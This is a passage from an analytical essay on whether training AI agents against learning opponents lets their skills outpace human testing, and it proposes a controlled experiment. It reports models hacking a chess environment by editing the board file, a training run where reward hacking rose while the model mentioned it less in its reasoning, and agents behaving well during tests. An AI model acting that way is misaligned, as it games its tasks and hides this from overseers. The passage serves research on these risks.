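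Developers can also stop training and test a saved copy, whose parameters no longer change, for a year if they want to. Step 6 therefore depends on people's decisions as well as on how fast agents learn, because skills outpace examination only if developers continue training or release the system before they finish examining it. Most published research on self-improvement still leaves room for such checks. Chen and colleagues found that nearly all the papers they surveyed described systems improved against a fixed outside standard, with people auditing the results. Systems that rewrite their own standard without human review were rare.

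Stopping training doesn't guarantee that testers will find every flaw. Go programs kept their weakness through years of use, and the kind of agent Ngo describes would behave well during tests. Sheth and colleagues propose overseers that learn alongside the system they monitor. That could turn oversight into an arms race, and KataGo's nine rounds of training against attackers showed that a defender can beat every attacker it has trained against and still lose to a new one.

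Another reply is that skills learned through competition have often transferred poorly. An agent that can hide behind boxes but can't use the skill to shelter something else poses little danger outside its training environment. Ngo himself noted in 2020 that agents had mastered Go and StarCraft without seeming to gain very general cognitive skills. Weak transfer makes unspecified skills matter less, but it doesn't reduce the number that agents acquire. SPIRAL's results also suggest that language models can carry some habits from games into other work.

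Winning is easier to define than what people want. The rules of chess define checkmate exactly, but nobody has an exact definition of a helpful answer. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes an experiment in which even an exact definition was not enough. The research organisation Palisade told language models to win at chess against Stockfish, a program they could not beat. OpenAI's o3 never won fairly, but it hacked the game's computer environment in 88 per cent of its runs, for example by editing the file that stored the board. The earlier o1-preview tried to hack it in 36 per cent of 123 runs.

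The rules of chess don't govern computer files, so a complete specification would also have to cover everything the models could do outside the game. Palisade's experiment shows how models respond to an instruction to win. It doesn't show that training against opponents makes them cheat, because the models had already been trained and their opponent, Stockfish, did not learn.

### What competition adds

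Training without opponents can also produce a specification gap. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any released model, that put direct pressure on what a model wrote in its reasoning. Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Signs of reward hacking (earning reward in ways the designers did not intend) became 26 per cent more common in the model's solutions, while words related to hacking became 61 per cent less common in its reasoning. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

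If the number of hacks also rose by 26 per cent, every 1,000 hacks at the start became 1,260 by the end, and the number left unmentioned rose from 112 to about 459. In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking at about the same rate throughout. Google takes this as evidence that the direct pressure on the reasoning made the model mention hacking less. Training produced this unwanted effect without a competing agent.

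Competition makes such problems harder to foresee by inspecting the rules. Suppose a fixed grader runs a program on the same 20 test cases every time. Writing the 20 answers into the program earns full marks throughout training, so a careful auditor could find this shortcut before training starts. In hide-and-seek, locking the ramps helps the hiders only once the seekers have learned to use them. To foresee this strategy, an auditor has to predict what the seekers will learn, then how the hiders will respond, and so on. With five plausible responses at each turn, four turns allow $5^4 = 625$ sequences, though many of these may end in similar behaviour, as the Core War programs from separate runs did.

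Much of this difficulty comes from changing tasks, which a program can also generate without rivals, as AdA's training showed. Rivalry also gives a learner a reason to influence another learner. A poker player who never bluffs is easy to read, so self-play rewards bluffing even though the rules don't mention it. This fits Ngo's concern about deception, but bluffing is a normal part of poker, and an agent trained on poker wouldn't necessarily deceive people elsewhere.

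Competition can also reduce a specification gap, because an opponent that exploits a weakness pushes the learner to correct it. Sheth and colleagues acknowledge that methods for generating varied attacks can make models more robust, but they say the same methods can produce failures that are harder to predict. Which effect is larger probably depends on whether the opponents search for the weaknesses that people care about.

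### Skills that are hard to measure

The best recent evidence for step 6 comes from AI systems in general. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models' abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. They work with METR, an evaluation organisation that rates a task's difficulty by how long people take to finish it. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's original results showed that the length of task leading models could complete doubled every four months. The November update added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer.

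Tests that keep up with this are expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates the human effort needed for 50 new tasks that each take a person 32 hours. Having two people attempt each one would take

$$50 \times 2 \times 32 = 3{,}200 \text{ hours}$$

of specialist work, which could easily cost more than a million dollars. Suppose models could complete 16-hour tasks when work on the new test began. If the test took six months to prepare and the length of task kept doubling every four months, the models would by then be able to complete tasks of about

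$$16 \times 2^{6/4} \approx 45 \text{ hours},$$

so the 32-hour tasks would be too easy by the time the test was ready. A year after the first test, one that kept pace with the models would need about eight times as many hours of human work.

METR's results, however, don't isolate the effect of competition, because they don't compare models trained against opponents with models trained on fixed tasks. Human testing would also cost the same for both. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically. Automatic checking makes these subjects well suited to reinforcement learning, with or without an opponent. Fast progress can therefore outpace testing without an arms race between agents.

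Progress is also less impressive where success is hard to check. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. People therefore cannot yet rely on AI systems to invent good tests of AI systems.

### An experiment that could settle it

Researchers could test what competition adds by training the same kind of agent in four ways in a new simulated arena.

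| Group | What the agent faces |
|---|---|
| Fixed | The same unchanging opponents throughout |
| Recorded | Saved opponents from a competitive run, in their original order |
| Adaptive | Tasks matched to its ability, with no opponents |
| Competitive | Opponents that learn in response to it |

The recorded group's opponents improve over time but do not adapt to the agent they are playing. If this group learned the same things as the competitive group, a changing series of opponents would be enough to teach them, and reciprocal adaptation would add little.

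Every group should receive the same total computing power, including what is used to produce its opponents and tasks. Because the competitive group would use perhaps half of its computing power to train opponents, the researchers should also compare agents after equal numbers of games. Otherwise, an agent with fixed opponents might learn more only because it had practised more.

Before training starts, a panel of forecasters would see the rules, the scoring and the simulator's code. They would list the behaviours they expected in each group, with probabilities, and register the list publicly. Judges who did not know which group an agent came from would later record what it had learned. If the forecasters gave behaviour $k$ a probability $p_k$, and $o_k$ is 1 if it appeared and 0 if it did not, their average error over $n$ behaviours is

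$$B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}(p_k-o_k)^2.$$

If forecasters gave fort-building an 80 per cent chance and riding on boxes 10 per cent, and both appeared, the squared errors would be 0.04 and 0.81, for an average of 0.425. This score leaves out behaviours that nobody listed, so the judges would have to count those separately. They should report both the number of unlisted behaviours and their share of all the behaviours that appeared, because forecasters have more chances to miss something when agents learn more. For example, four unlisted behaviours out of 20 are no more surprising than two out of ten.

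Some surprises would be due to chance. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest running a system for a while, then copying it and letting the copies continue with different random numbers. If copies of the same agent learned very different things, even someone who understood the rules perfectly could not have predicted which behaviours would appear in a single run.

To test steps 5 and 6, examiners would have a fixed number of hours to examine each saved version before the next one arrived. A longer examination afterwards would show how many skills they had missed. The researchers could look for unspecified goals by changing the scoring at the end and giving the agents time to adjust. A behaviour that persisted after it stopped being useful might be a sign of such a goal, although it might only be a habit.

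The claim would gain strong support if the competitive agents surprised forecasters more than all three other groups, and if examiners fell further behind them. If the adaptive agents were equally surprising, changing tasks would be the more likely cause. If even the agents with fixed opponents were as surprising, the specification gap would be a general problem of training, and removing rivals would not solve it. Competition might also teach skills faster without making them harder to predict, which would support step 5 but not the claim that people cannot keep up.

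A result from one arena could depend on its rules, so researchers would need to repeat the experiment in several, including some where language models compete. Language models would make a useful comparison because they have already learned many human tactics, which might make their behaviour easier to forecast than that of agents starting from random networks. Some funding is available for such work, since Google DeepMind (2026) and its partners announced 10 million dollars for multi-agent safety research in June.
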